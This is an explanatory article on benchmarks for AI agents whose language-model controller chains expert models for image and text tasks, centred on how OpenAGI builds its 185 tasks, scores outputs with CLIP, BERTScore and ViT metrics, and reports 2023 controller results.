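# Benchmarks for AI agents that chain expert models across images and text

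## How a language model solves a task by chaining expert models

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, works mainly with text. Specialised models already exist for many tasks involving pictures, recordings and video, such as sharpening photographs or transcribing speech. Around 2023, researchers began to combine the two in AI agents. The language model takes a request in ordinary words, selects the specialised models it needs, and runs them one after another until it has an answer. Researchers measure how well a language model does this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results.

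The language model in such an agent is the controller, which reads the request, chooses the tools and passes data between them. An expert model does one job, such as colourising, detecting objects or translating. A tool is anything the controller can call, including expert models, image operations, search services and other programs. A modality is a type of input or output data, such as text, image or audio.

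### A German caption for a noisy photograph

Suppose a user uploads an old greyscale photograph, speckled with noise, and asks for a caption in German. Ge, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAGI*, put this request into their benchmark, and the human-written solution to it uses four expert models. None of their experts can do the whole job. The captioner writes in English, and the translator cannot take in an image. The photograph also needs repair, because expert models depend heavily on the kind of data they learned from and often do badly on anything else. The controller therefore has to find a route from the damaged photo to a German sentence, and a sensible one looks like this:

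| Step | Job | Expert model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denoise | Restormer | The uploaded photo | A clean greyscale photo |
| 2 | Colourise | Colorizer | The photo from step 1 | A clean colour photo |
| 3 | Caption | ViT-GPT2 | The photo from step 2 | An English sentence |
| 4 | Translate | T5 | The sentence from step 3 | A German sentence |

If the photo shows a dog on a beach, Restormer removes the speckle and returns a new image file, which Colorizer turns into another with blue water and yellow sand. ViT-GPT2 captions the coloured image with something like "a dog running on a beach". T5 translates that caption into German without access to the image, so if ViT-GPT2 misidentifies the dog as a sheep, the translation will contain the same error.

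The controller's own contribution is the plan: the tools to be called, with their order and the data each receives. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *m&m's*, a benchmark of tasks with one to three tools, write a plan of *m* calls as

*P* = [*t*₁(*a* = *v*, …), *t*₂(*a* = *v*, …), …, *t*ₘ(*a* = *v*, …)]

where each *t* is a tool, each *a* the name of one of its arguments and each *v* the value the controller supplies. The output of any call can serve as a value in a later one. Two separate skills go into writing such a list. Tool selection is the choice of the *t*s, here a denoiser, a colouriser, a captioner and a translator. Tool invocation is calling a chosen tool correctly, with valid argument names and values, so that the colouriser gets an image under the name it expects and gets the denoised file, not the original upload.

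The plan for the German caption is linear, meaning it is a single sequence. A non-linear plan has branches that join. Suppose the user sends the same noisy greyscale photo with an English question that is missing a word, and wants the answer in German. One branch denoises and colourises the photo, and the other fills in the missing word. Both results go to a visual question answering model, which takes an image and a question as input, and a translation model then puts the answer into German. The two branches can run at the same time, but both must finish before the question answering model can start.

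### HuggingGPT and Visual ChatGPT

Two systems from March 2023, both with authors at Microsoft Research Asia, made this design popular. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song et al., 2023) connected ChatGPT to Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models with written descriptions of what they do. The paper proposed that language could serve as the common interface, with a language model managing the expert models using only their descriptions. Adding an expert then requires a description but no retraining.

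HuggingGPT works in four stages. In the planning stage, ChatGPT receives the request, a list of the 24 supported task types and some worked examples. For each step, it fills in a template with the task's name, an identifying number, the numbers of any tasks it depends on, and its arguments. The denoised photo does not exist yet when ChatGPT writes the plan, so the colouriser's entry holds a placeholder with the number of the denoising task. The program replaces the placeholder with the real file once that task has finished.

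The next stage is model selection. Hugging Face may offer too many models for one type of task to describe in a single prompt, so HuggingGPT keeps the models of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads and gives ChatGPT the top few as a multiple-choice question. Downloads are a rough guide to quality, and Shen and colleagues defend them only "to some extent". Tool selection in HuggingGPT therefore involves two decisions, which type of task to run and which model to run it with. OpenAGI lists one model for each type, so it requires only the first decision.

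In the execution stage, the program runs the chosen models, handling tasks in parallel when they don't depend on each other. In the response stage, ChatGPT receives the plan, the names of the models and their results, and writes an answer for the user.

*Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) gave ChatGPT access to 22 models for understanding, generating and editing images. ChatGPT could not take images as input at the time, so a component called the Prompt Manager converted all visual information into text. It described each model by its name, when to use it, and the format of its input and output. It represented each image by a file name that contained an identifier for the image, the operation that produced it, the identifier of the input image, and the name of the original upload. ChatGPT could tell from the name alone that a file held, for example, the edges of an earlier picture.

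In Wu and colleagues' main example, a user uploads a photo of a yellow flower and asks for a red flower based on the photo's depth, redrawn as a cartoon. The system runs a model that estimates depth, passes the depth map to a model that generates a red flower to fit it, and passes that image to a model that changes the style. The system chooses these steps one at a time instead of writing them out in advance. After each result, the prompt makes ChatGPT determine whether another tool is needed, and the chain ends when none is.

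HuggingGPT plans every step before running any of them, while Visual ChatGPT chooses each call after the previous one has returned. Shen and colleagues saw weaknesses in both approaches. An agent that decides step by step needs many more queries to the language model and can fall into an endless loop after one bad step. An agent that plans everything at once always produces a plan, but its steps may be wrong.

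Later benchmarks have expanded this design considerably. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests controllers that accept images directly. Its 232 tools are reached through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting language models to outside programs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) has more than 500 tools and a simulated user who can change the request halfway through. *VTC-Bench* (2026) is closer to the original idea and uses chains of operations from OpenCV, a standard library of image-processing functions.

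### How many plans are possible

OpenAGI has fourteen expert models. If a task is known to need four different ones, the controller must choose from 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 = 24,024 ordered sequences. In practice it must also work out how many models to use, and the number of possible sequences rises steeply with that number. OpenAGI's longest linear tasks need six models, which allows 2,162,160 sequences. M³-Bench has 232 tools, so a plan that uses four different tools has about 2.8 billion possible sequences.

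Most of these sequences cannot run because they give an expert the wrong type of data, such as a photograph to a translator or a sentence to an image denoiser. When Ge and colleagues restrict what a controller may write, they require each expert to accept the type of data that the previous one produced, and they forbid using the same expert twice. Two of the fourteen experts answer questions and need two inputs each, so they do not fit into a single chain. The other twelve form 11,880 sequences of four without repeats, of which 1,200 meet the data-type requirement. Of those, 528 start with an image and end with text, as the German caption task requires.

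That is a large reduction, but it still leaves 528 plans when the user wants one. One of them deblurs the photo, enlarges it, assigns it a class label and then judges whether the label sounds positive or negative. Each step in this chain accepts the type of data the previous step produces, but the result is useless. Types don't distinguish content, so a noisy photo and a clean one both count as images, and an English sentence and a German one both count as text.

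A tool graph shows the same rule as a network, with an arrow from one tool to another if the second may follow the first. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) built such a graph in *TaskBench* from 23 kinds of Hugging Face model. It has 225 arrows, more than two-fifths of all possible ordered pairs. A controller that relied on types alone would have many tools to choose from at nearly every step.

Choosing the order of the experts is also difficult. The four experts for the German caption can be arranged in 24 orders, but only two have compatible input and output types: denoise then colourise, or colourise then denoise, with captioning and translation after. A photo that is noisy, blurred, grey and too small needs four repair tools, each of which takes an image and returns an image, so all 24 orders pass the type test. Ge and colleagues show that one order can leave visibly more noise and worse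 colour than another, but the controller cannot use types to choose between them.

### Four causes of failure

Suppose the German caption describes a cat on a sofa, but the photo shows a dog on a beach. It's impossible to tell from the caption alone what went wrong. There are four main possible causes, and they need different fixes.

The controller may have chosen the wrong tool. It may have skipped the denoiser, or used an image classifier, which returns a label, when the task needed a captioner. Poor tool descriptions make such errors more likely. When Wu and colleagues removed or blurred the text explaining when to use each model, their system treated a request to change an image's style as a request to replace an object in it. When they removed a tool's name, the system guessed names until it found a real one or encountered an error. These were single demonstrations, so they do not show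 how often such errors occur.

The controller can choose the right tool and still call it incorrectly. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, lists "incorrect tool used" and "tool used incorrectly" as separate failures. ToolScan, a 2024 catalogue of tool-use errors summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), has seven types, three of which concern arguments: the wrong name, the wrong value or the wrong type of value. Wrong calls that crash are easy to find, but some run without an error. For example, if the controller gives the colouriser the original upload instead of the denoised image, the chain still finishes, but the denoiser's output is never used.

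A chain can also fail when the plan is right but an expert model is too weak for its part. Three annotators checked each plan for *m&m's* and unanimously approved 1,565. Ma and colleagues then examined what those plans produced and discarded 349, more than a fifth, for poor results, often because a tool in the middle of the chain had returned something wrong or nothing at all. A better controller would have helped only if it noticed the bad result and tried another route.

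Finally, the controller may have misread the request. For example, it may have planned to list objects when the user wanted a caption, or used the wrong photo when the user had uploaded two. The plan can then have no errors and still solve the wrong task. Wu and colleagues designed their system to ask the user for details when a command is ambiguous, but controllers do not reliably do this by themselves. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites a 2024 study of unclear instructions, which found that models tend to make up a plausible value for missing information instead of asking for it.

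Recent error counts differ on which cause matters most. Zhou and colleagues found that gaps persisted in arguments and plan structure. *EgoBench* (2026), which uses first-person video, traced most failures to faulty logic and to misunderstanding what the user and the video referred to, and relatively few to badly formed calls. The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) found large differences even among four benchmarks for simulated robots. On two of them, models often failed to call a tool they needed (36% and 45% of errors). On the other two, the most common error was calling a tool and then ignoring its output (47% and 43%). None of the four causes quite covers this error, which can arise only in an agent that reads results as it goes.

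### What each kind of measurement can detect

Scoring the final output, as OpenAGI does, can detect all four failures (a misread request, a wrong tool, a wrong call and a weak expert) but doesn't show which one occurred. Comparing the controller's plan with a reference plan, which the benchmark stores as correct, reveals wrong tools and, if the comparison includes arguments, wrong calls. In this comparison, a misread request looks like a wrong tool, and a weak expert goes undetected because the plan doesn't have to be run. The pass rate in *m&m's*, the share of plans that run without error, detects only the calls that crash. In HuggingGPT's own tests, human raters judged 91% of GPT-3.5's plans executable but 63% of the requests solved. Controlled experiments change one thing and hold the rest fixed. For instance, *Beyond Task Success* (2026) gives every controller the same 27 tools, so that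 a weak tool puts them all at the same disadvantage. Tests on realistic tasks mostly check the answer or the final state of the system, so they have the same strengths and limits as output scoring unless they also record the calls. Studies that train the controller, or take its tools away, report a change in one of these scores, so they miss any effect that the score can't detect.

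## How OpenAGI builds tasks from input and output types

Scoring a final output requires a correct answer to compare it with. Writing one by hand for every photograph and text would be slow, so Ge and colleagues took photographs and texts that already came with answers, damaged them, and had the controller plan how to undo the damage. In most tasks the plan must also include interpreting the repaired input, for example by captioning a photo or answering a question about it.

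### From expert models to damaged data

Ge and colleagues began by picking fourteen expert models from Hugging Face and GitHub and sorting them by the modality of their input and output. Restormer counts twice because it does two jobs. The last column gives the number of benchmark tasks that require each expert, counted from the full task list in the paper's appendix.

| Job | Expert model | Input | Output | Tasks |
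|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourise | Colorizer | Image | Image | 88 |
| Enlarge (super-resolution) | Swin2SR | Image | Image | 88 |
| Denoise | Restormer | Image | Image | 88 |
| Deblur | Restormer | Image | Image | 88 |
| Classify | ViT | Image | Text | 30 |
| Detect objects | DETR | Image | Text | 30 |
| Caption | ViT-GPT2 | Image | Text | 30 |
| Generate an image | Stable Diffusion | Text | Image | 2 |
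| Judge sentiment | FinBERT | Text | Text | 4 |
| Summarise | BART | Text | Text | 4 |
| Translate into German | T5 | Text | Text | 85 |
| Fill in a missing word | DistilRoBERTa | Text | Text | 42 |
| Answer a question about an image | GIT | Image and text | Text | 60 |
| Answer a question about a document | DistilBERT | Two texts | Text | 8 |

The next step was to find data that the experts could handle. Ge and colleagues looked for datasets that matched or resembled what each expert had learned from, and settled on six:

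- ImageNet-1K has about a million photos, each with one of 1,000 class labels.
- COCO has more than 200,000 photos of everyday scenes, with the objects in them marked.
- CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with short summaries.
- SST2 has sentences from film reviews, with human ratings of their sentiment.
- TextVQA has questions that require reading the writing in a picture.
- SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia articles, and each answer is a stretch of the article's own text.

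Several experts closely match the benchmark's datasets. The full names of the BART, GIT and DistilBERT versions end in "cnn", "textvqa" and "squad" respectively. FinBERT fits less well because it was built for financial text, and SST2 consists of film reviews. *Formal-LLM* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) reuses the benchmark but lists a different sentiment model, fine-tuned on SST2, and a fifteenth tool, GPT-2, for generating text. Scores from different papers may therefore come from slightly different sets of tools, even when the tasks have the same names.

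Ge and colleagues then damaged the data. They could blur a photo, add random noise, remove its colour or lower its resolution. In text, they replaced one randomly chosen word with a mask, which marks the gap. The controller's plan has to repair these degraded inputs before the rest of the task can go well. (VTC-Bench also damages images on purpose.) Ge and colleagues list translation as a sixth method, but every text input in the benchmark is in English, and translation only changes the language of the answer to German.

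Ge and colleagues removed the word "with" from the sentence "A big burly grizzly bear is shown with grass in the background" and asked for a German translation. A good plan is to fill in the missing word and then translate the sentence.

When the task is to restore a photo, the correct answer is the undamaged original. When the task is to describe or interpret something, the correct answer is the label, caption or summary that came with the dataset. The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to write new answers. It works less well in three cases.

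OpenAGI's datasets are in English, so a machine translator had to supply the German reference answers. In one sentence about a grizzly bear, the English original places the grass in the background, but the German reference places the bear there. A chain of expert models that translated the sentence correctly would match this reference less closely than a chain that made the same mistake.

Greyscale photos cause a different problem, because removing colour destroys information that no expert model can recover. Ge and colleagues describe colourising as adding "plausible" colour. If the original shows a red car and the colouriser paints it blue, the result is plausible but differs from the reference.

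Random masking can also remove a word that can't be recovered. One of the paper's sample questions asks what number is on a player's jersey, with "on" masked. Almost any language model can restore that word. If "number" had been masked instead, the word-filling model might have guessed "logo", since it has no access to the photo, and the question answering model would then have answered a different question. In all three cases, the controller can lose points even if its plan is perfect.

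### Six categories and 185 tasks

Ge and colleagues sort their tasks into the same six groups of input and output as the experts. Each group has a typical task:

- **Image to image.** The input is a blurry greyscale photo and the request is for the regular image. The plan deblurs and colourises it.
- **Image to text.** The input is a photo with all four kinds of damage, and the request is for the names of the objects in English. The plan needs four repairs and then the object detector. The answer in the paper's sample is "bear".
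- **Text to image.** The input is an English sentence with a masked word. The plan fills the gap and passes the sentence to Stable Diffusion, which generates a picture.
- **Text to text.** The grizzly sentence belongs here.
- **Image and text to text.** The jersey question comes with a noisy, blurry greyscale photo. The plan repairs both and passes them to GIT. The answer is 22.
- **Two texts to text.** The input is a passage about Super Bowl 50 and a question about the game's theme, each with a masked word, and the request is for an answer in German. The plan uses the word-filling model twice, once for each text, before question answering and translation. The reference is "Goldener Jahrestag", a literal rendering of "golden anniversary".

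A photo can have or lack each of the four kinds of damage, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Ge and colleagues leave out the one with no damage, so 15 remain.

| Category | Choices | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Image to image | 15 combinations of damage | 15 |
| Image to text | 15 combinations × 3 outputs (caption, class label, object names) × 2 languages | 90 |
| Text to image | Sentence intact or masked | 2 |
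| Text to text | Text intact or masked × 5 results (summary or sentiment in either language, or a translation) | 10 |
| Image and text to text | 15 combinations × question intact or masked × 2 languages | 60 |
| Two texts to text | Document intact or masked × question intact or masked × 2 languages | 8 |

Each of the 15 combinations therefore appears in 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 tasks, and the total is

15 × 11 + 2 + 10 + 8 = 185.

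Ge and colleagues list exactly these tasks in their appendix. They call the 117 tasks in the first four categories linear and the 68 in the last two non-linear.

Only 32 of the 68 tasks in the last two categories, which are labeled non-linear, need a plan with two branches of tools. Every task in these categories has two inputs, but the plan has two branches only if both inputs need repair. Both do in the 30 image questions with a masked word and in two document questions. In the other 36 tasks, at least one input goes straight to the question answering model. If a user supplies a noisy photo and an intact question, for example, the controller can denoise the photo, answer the question and translate the answer in a single sequence. One of the 68 tasks, answering an English question about an intact English document in English, needs only one expert.

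OpenAGI's 185 tasks are best understood as a grid, made by filling the gaps in a handful of sentence templates, whereas TaskBench generates its tasks from a tool graph. Of the 185, 165 start from a damaged image, and only eight have no damage at all. No task asks for a caption of a clean photo. The published version of the paper suggests more variety than the full task list contains. Ge and colleagues illustrate the category with two texts by describing the translation and summary of two film reviews, but all eight tasks in that category are questions about a document.

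The tasks also use some experts far more often than others. Each of the four image repairs appears in 88 tasks, while the summariser and the sentiment model appear in four each and Stable Diffusion in two. A controller that never colourises will therefore get nearly half of the tasks at least partly wrong, whereas never summarising would affect only four. An average over the 185 tasks mostly measures how well the controller plans image repair. There are also fewer separate tests than the task count suggests, because a controller that can plan a caption for a noisy photo can usually plan one for a blurry photo too.

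### The difficulty level and the samples

Ge and colleagues give each task a difficulty level, which is the number of models in a human-written solution. Levels run from 1 to 7, and most tasks fall in the middle:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 9 | 30 | 52 | 54 | 32 | 7 | 1 |

In the only task at level 7, the user supplies a photo with all four kinds of damage and a question with a masked word, and wants the answer in German. The task requires four image repairs, one text repair, a question answering model and a translator. Nine tasks need only one model, although Ge and colleagues describe all 185 as multi-step.

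Nine of the printed levels, spread across several values, differ by one from a simple count of the experts required. For example, producing a German class label from a photo with all four kinds of damage is level 6, but producing a German caption from the same photo is level 5. Both tasks need six experts: four to repair the photo, one to interpret it and one to translate. These differences look like mistakes, and they are too few to affect an overall score, but the levels need recounting before results are grouped by them.

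A more serious limitation is that the level measures how long a plan is, not how hard it is to find. For example, one level 4 task is to restore a photo with all four kinds of damage. The repairs can run in any of 24 orders, but some work better than others. Another level 4 task is to answer, in German, a masked question about a masked document. This leaves far less room for a bad order, because both texts need repair before the question answering model reads them and the translation has to come last.

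Each of the 185 tasks comes with 100 damaged samples, so the benchmark has 18,500 samples in all. The controller receives only the task description and writes one plan for it, which OpenAGI then runs on the samples. With 100 samples, one unusually easy or difficult photo has little influence on a plan's score, but the benchmark still has only 185 planning problems. The controller also can't adapt its plan to individual photos. Some photos might come out better if the denoiser ran before the deblurrer and others if it ran after, but the plan must use one order for the whole set.

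### The request lists the damage

A typical request reads "Given noisy image how to return the regular image step by step?" The word "noisy" indicates that the controller should use the denoiser. Similarly, "blurry" indicates the deblurrer, "grayscale" the colouriser, "low-resolutioned" the model that enlarges images, "clozed" (text with a word missing) the word-filling model, and "German" the translator. In some experiments, Ge and colleagues also listed the expert models in the prompt under names such as "Image Denoising" and "Image Deblurring", which closely match the wording of the requests.

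The controller therefore does not need access to the image, and it need not be a language model. A lookup table with fourteen entries, one for each expert, is enough to find the right experts for all 185 tasks, and a fixed rule (repair the inputs, then interpret them, then translate) turns them into a plan that runs, though not always with the best order of repairs. Because such a simple program could do so well, a high score is limited evidence of planning ability. A low score is more informative, because it means that the controller failed at something a lookup table can do. Without worked examples, most of the 2023 language models that Ge and colleagues tried struggled to write a valid plan at all, and GPT-3.5 tended to repeat itself.

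The requests had to describe the damage in words because the controllers that Ge and colleagues tested worked only with text and could not otherwise detect that a photo was noisy. Controllers that accept images, like those in M³-Bench, don't need these descriptions. Removing the adjectives from the requests would produce a harder test from the same data, because the controller would have to detect that a photo is blurry before it could plan to deblur it. The test would also be closer to real use, since someone who uploads an old photo and asks for a caption is unlikely to mention that it has Gaussian noise.

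The damage is also more uniform than in real photos, because Ge and colleagues apply the same few filters to every image. The images also resemble those the experts were trained on. When Ge and colleagues ran one chain of four repairs on photos from different sources, in most cases it restored only a few colours correctly and left noise and blur that were easy to see. On such photos, a controller could choose the same plan as a human and still produce a poor picture. Using familiar data reduces the influence of weak experts on the score, which helps to measure planning, but it also makes the score a poorer guide to how a system would perform on a user's own photos.

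The grid makes the benchmark easy to extend. A fifth kind of image damage, with an expert to repair it, would raise the number of damage combinations from 15 to 31. At 11 tasks for each combination, that would add 176 tasks and nearly double the benchmark. A third language for the answers would add 85 tasks. Ge and colleagues designed the platform so that users could add their own experts and tasks, and planned to add video, audio and several models for the same job. Most of the new tasks would resemble the old ones, though, so the number of tasks would grow much faster than their variety.

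A grid also makes it easy to compare tasks that differ in only one way, which are rare among tasks collected from real users. A researcher can test captioning on a noisy photo, then on one that is both noisy and blurry, and leave everything else unchanged. Any drop in the score comes from the blur and the step needed to repair it.

### Open-ended tasks

OpenAGI also includes tasks without a fixed answer. For these, Ge and colleagues add Google Search, Wikipedia, the calculation service Wolfram Alpha and other tools from LangChain, a software library for connecting language models to other programs.

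In OpenAGI's main example, a user asks for a work of art on the theme "Gao Shan Liu Shui", a Chinese phrase meaning "high mountain and flowing water". GPT-3.5 wrote a non-linear plan, and the expert models carried it out to produce a painting, a poem and a piece of music. Vicuna-7B, a much smaller open model, was the controller in another example, which produced a travel report.

These requests avoid several weaknesses of the 185 benchmark tasks. "Gao Shan Liu Shui" doesn't name any tool, so the controller has to choose outputs that suit the theme, in this case a painting, a poem and some music. Music also falls outside the six categories, which cover only images and text. But there is no original painting to compare the new one with, and a different controller might reasonably have produced a dance or a short film, so a person has to judge the result. Ge and colleagues present the examples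 as demonstrations, without scores. The examples show that the system can handle such a request at least once, but not how often it succeeds or whether another controller would do better.

The project has since moved towards this more flexible use. Its code repository, which agiresearch maintains, now offers OpenAGI as a package for building agents that run on AIOS, an operating system for AI agents. The repository provides only a link to the 2023 paper's implementation.

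## Scoring the final output: OpenAGI's results

OpenAGI runs each plan on the task's 100 samples and compares the results with the correct answers. Demanding an exact match would fail almost everything, because two good captions rarely share every word and a restored photo never matches the original pixel for pixel. Ge and colleagues therefore score similarity, and use a different metric for each type of output:

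| Metric | What it compares | Tasks in the full set |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | A generated picture and the sentence it should illustrate | 2 |
| BERTScore | A text answer and the reference text | 168 |
| ViT score | A restored photo and the undamaged original | 15 |

All three rely on neural networks that turn a text or an image into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent its content. The metric then takes the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

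cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A cosine of 1 means the network represents two things in the same way, and a cosine near 0 means their representations have little in common.

### What the three metrics miss

OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures with captions, so that a picture and a sentence that fits it get similar embeddings. The version that Ge and colleagues use is

CLIP score = max(100 × cos(picture, sentence), 0).

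The CLIP score needs no reference picture, which suits this task because thousands of different pictures could illustrate a sentence about a grizzly bear in the grass. However, CLIP reduces the sentence to a single embedding, so details such as the number of bears, or which bear stands in front, easily get lost. The cosine similarity is also typically only about 0.3, even for a picture and caption that fit well. If Ge and colleagues normalised the scores simply by dividing them by 100, then 0.3 is close to the best result anyone could expect.

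BERTScore works word by word. A language model called BERT gives each word an embedding that depends on the words around it. For each word in the answer, the metric finds the most similar word in the reference, and the average of these similarities is the precision, *P*. Doing the same from the reference to the answer gives the recall, *R*. OpenAGI uses the combination

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

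Suppose the reference is "a dog running on a beach" and the answer is "a dog". Both words of the answer have close matches in the reference, so precision (*P*) is high, but "running" and "beach" have none in the answer, so recall (*R*) is lower. If *P* were 1 and *R* were 0.6, *F*₁ would be 0.75.

BERTScore works well for captions and summaries but poorly for short answers that are either right or wrong. BERT learns from the contexts in which words appear, and "positive" and "negative" appear in very similar ones, so a chain that gets the sentiment of a film review backwards can still earn much of the score. So can a chain that gives a jersey number as 23 when the right answer is 22. Of OpenAGI's 168 text tasks, 132 require this kind of answer, which may be a class label, a list of objects, a sentiment or the answer to a question, and only 36 require a caption, a summary or a translated text.

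The ViT score is the cosine between two images' embeddings from a Vision Transformer, a type of network often used to recognise what is in a picture. Such a network should give a slightly noisy photo of a dog an embedding much like that of a clean one. That is a drawback here because the plan has to repair noise, blur and missing colour, and a controller that leaves out the colouriser may lose very little of its score. The damaged photo's score before any repair would be a useful baseline. Without it, a ViT score of 0.75 could mean that a chain repaired most of the damage or barely changed the photo.

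Ge and colleagues cite earlier claims that such metrics agree with human judgement, but they did not have people rate OpenAGI's own outputs. A metric can rank full sentences well and still handle one-word answers badly, so agreement in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. *X-Planner* (2026), a recent paper on planning for robots, uses BERTScore to compare predicted plans with reference plans, and warns that the score is not a task-success rate. It also has a language model rate each plan's accuracy, continuity and overall reasonableness. The paper's own system came second of four on both measures, which is mildly reassuring, but a language model's rating can't replace a human one.

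Later work by Li and colleagues reuses OpenAGI's tasks and the same three metrics, as does *AIOS Compiler* (2024), which treats a language model as an interpreter for programs written in ordinary language.

### From free text to a plan that runs

The controllers in the main experiments wrote their plans in ordinary prose, which a program can't run. Each plan must be converted into a list of expert models, and the conversion can add or remove errors.

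In an early version of the paper, Ge and colleagues used a text similarity model to match each step to the nearest expert name. One request was to restore a blurry, greyscale, low-resolution photo. GPT-3.5 wrote six steps, which the similarity model converted as follows:

| GPT-3.5's step, shortened | Expert after conversion |
|---|---|
| Collect more images to make a sharper version | Deblurring |
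| Run a deblurring algorithm | Deblurring |
| Run a denoising algorithm | Deblurring |
| Increase the resolution | Super-resolution |
| Enhance the contrast | Colourising |
| Sharpen the image | Denoising |

GPT-3.5's plan didn't mention colour, so it would have left the photo grey. The conversion accidentally fixed this by turning contrast enhancement into colourising, but it also replaced the denoiser in the plan with another deblurrer. Ge and colleagues attribute the repeated names in such plans to GPT-3.5's repetitive writing, but in this example the conversion introduced two of the three deblurring steps.

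The final version uses GPT-3.5 as the parser. The prompt contains a list of expert names, and GPT-3.5 has to extract a sequence of them from the controller's answer and drop any name not on the list. A language model should handle varied wording better than a similarity score does. However, the list printed in the paper includes only thirteen of the benchmark's fourteen experts. It omits Fill Mask, which restores a masked word.

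Of the 185 tasks, 42 include masked text, and a good plan for any of them needs Fill Mask. If the experiments used the list as printed, the parser would delete the first step of a correct plan for these tasks. The translator would then receive the grizzly sentence with the gap unfilled. The chain would still run, and most of the German words would match the reference, so the score would often drop only slightly. It would drop more for a question whose meaning depends on the missing word.

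The printed prompt alone isn't enough to tell whether this happened, because the code that Ge and colleagues ran may have had a complete list. It would be worth checking the code before reusing the scores. An incomplete list would lower the scores of the better controllers most, because a controller that never selects Fill Mask would be unaffected. It could also distort comparisons with the models that Ge and colleagues trained, which could write only valid expert names and so did not need the parser.

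### Zero-shot and few-shot scores from 2023

In the zero-shot setting, the controller received only the request. In the few-shot setting, the prompt also contained a few requests with their solutions. Ge and colleagues reported these results for three commercial models, all long since superseded:

| Controller (2023) | Setting | CLIP score | BERTScore | ViT score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
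| GPT-3.5 | Zero-shot | 0 | 0.1914 | 0.2437 | 0.1450 |
| GPT-3.5 | Few-shot | 0 | 0.3820 | 0.7497 | 0.3772 |
| Claude 2 | Zero-shot | 0 | 0.2111 | 0.4082 | 0.2064 |
| Claude 2 | Few-shot | 0.2543 | 0.5038 | 0.5416 | 0.4332 |
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 0 | 0.2076 | 0.5058 | 0.2378 |
| GPT-4 | Few-shot | 0.3055 | 0.6307 | 0.6480 | 0.5281 |

Examples more than doubled the overall score of all three models. GPT-4 gained the most and had the highest overall score both with and without examples. But GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 at restoring photos when both were given examples.

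Every zero-shot CLIP score was 0, including those of the smaller open models that Ge and colleagues tested. An average of exactly 0 suggests that no plan produced a picture, because even a picture that has little to do with a sentence usually scores somewhat above zero. The other averages probably also combine how often a plan works with how good its output is when it does. GPT-3.5's few-shot BERTScore of 0.38, for example, could come from plans that all ran and gave mediocre answers, or from plans that failed half the time and did well otherwise.

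The zero-shot setting was also harsh because the basic prompt described the problem and asked for a solution in steps without naming the available experts. Nothing in it told the controller that the system had a colouriser and a deblurrer but no contrast enhancer. GPT-3.5's suggestion to collect more images would be reasonable advice for a photographer, but a program with fourteen fixed tools can't act on it. A low zero-shot score therefore partly reflects the controller's lack of information about its tools.

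The few-shot setting, by contrast, gave the controller a lot of help, because the tasks combine the same elements in different ways and an example can be very similar to the test request. In one printed prompt, the first example restores a photo with all four kinds of damage, using super-resolution, denoising, deblurring and colourising in that order. The new request is to restore a photo with the same damage except noise, so the controller can get a perfect answer by copying the example and deleting the denoiser.

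None of the three models in that demonstration succeeded. GPT-3.5 deleted the colouriser and kept the denoiser, so the photo would have stayed grey. Two much smaller models, LLaMA-7B and Flan-T5-Large, listed the three correct repairs, but LLaMA-7B then added a classifier and a translator, and Flan-T5-Large added a captioner and a translator. Both chains would have returned German text to a user who wanted a photo. All three answers used the right names in the right format, a large improvement on the zero-shot attempts, in which LLaMA-7B and Flan-T5-Large produced nothing usable. Much of the gain from examples probably came from learning this format.

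### Tool names and descriptions in the prompt

If the main problem with zero-shot requests is that the controller lacks information about its tools, listing them should help. Ge and colleagues tried two longer prompts. In both, the controller is a planner that writes a to-do list for a robot, must keep the list as short as possible, and may use only the models provided. The first prompt gives only the names of the fourteen expert models. The second adds a sentence on when each is useful and, for most, what input it takes.

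Fuller tool descriptions improved plans in some cases but not in others. This is surprising because vaguer descriptions led to mistakes in *Visual ChatGPT*, but some of that system's tools did similar jobs. OpenAGI's tool names closely match the wording of its requests, so an extra sentence about each tool probably adds little.

The wording of the prompts makes the comparison harder to interpret. Compared with the basic zero-shot prompt, the others add both a list of tools and an instruction to be brief. That instruction may hurt the controller, since the usual mistake in a task with four kinds of damage is to leave out a repair. The comparison between names and descriptions is cleaner, but the prompt with descriptions, as printed, covers only thirteen experts. This time the deblurrer is missing, even though the request in the prompt concerns a blurry photo. If it was also missing in the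 experiments, the controller was at a disadvantage when using descriptions in the 88 tasks that involve blur. The descriptions of the two question answering experts also don't make clear that these experts need two inputs, which is what a controller would most need to know to plan with them.

### The weight of two tasks

The overall score is the plain mean of the three metric averages. For GPT-3.5 with examples, this is

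(0 + 0.3820 + 0.7497) / 3 = 0.3772.

Each metric therefore counts for a third of the score, regardless of how many tasks it covers. In the full benchmark, the two text-to-image tasks together count as much as the 168 tasks with text output, so each text-to-image task has 84 times the weight of a text-output task.

This can change the ranking. GPT-3.5's few-shot CLIP score was 0, and GPT-4's was 0.3055. If GPT-3.5 had matched GPT-4 on that metric and done everything else exactly as before, its overall score would have been

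(0.3055 + 0.3820 + 0.7497) / 3 = 0.4791,

which is higher than Claude 2's 0.4332. At most two tasks decided which of these models came second.

Weighting each metric by its number of tasks in the full set gives GPT-3.5 a somewhat higher score than the published one:

(2 × 0 + 168 × 0.3820 + 15 × 0.7497) / 185 = 75.42 / 185 ≈ 0.41.

The change matters most for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta that Ge and colleagues trained with RLTF, which uses the benchmark score of the controller's own plans as the reward. The published figures put it level with few-shot GPT-3.5. Weighted by task, it falls well behind:

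| Controller (2023) | Plain mean of the metrics | Weighted by task count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, few-shot | 0.5281 | 0.63 |
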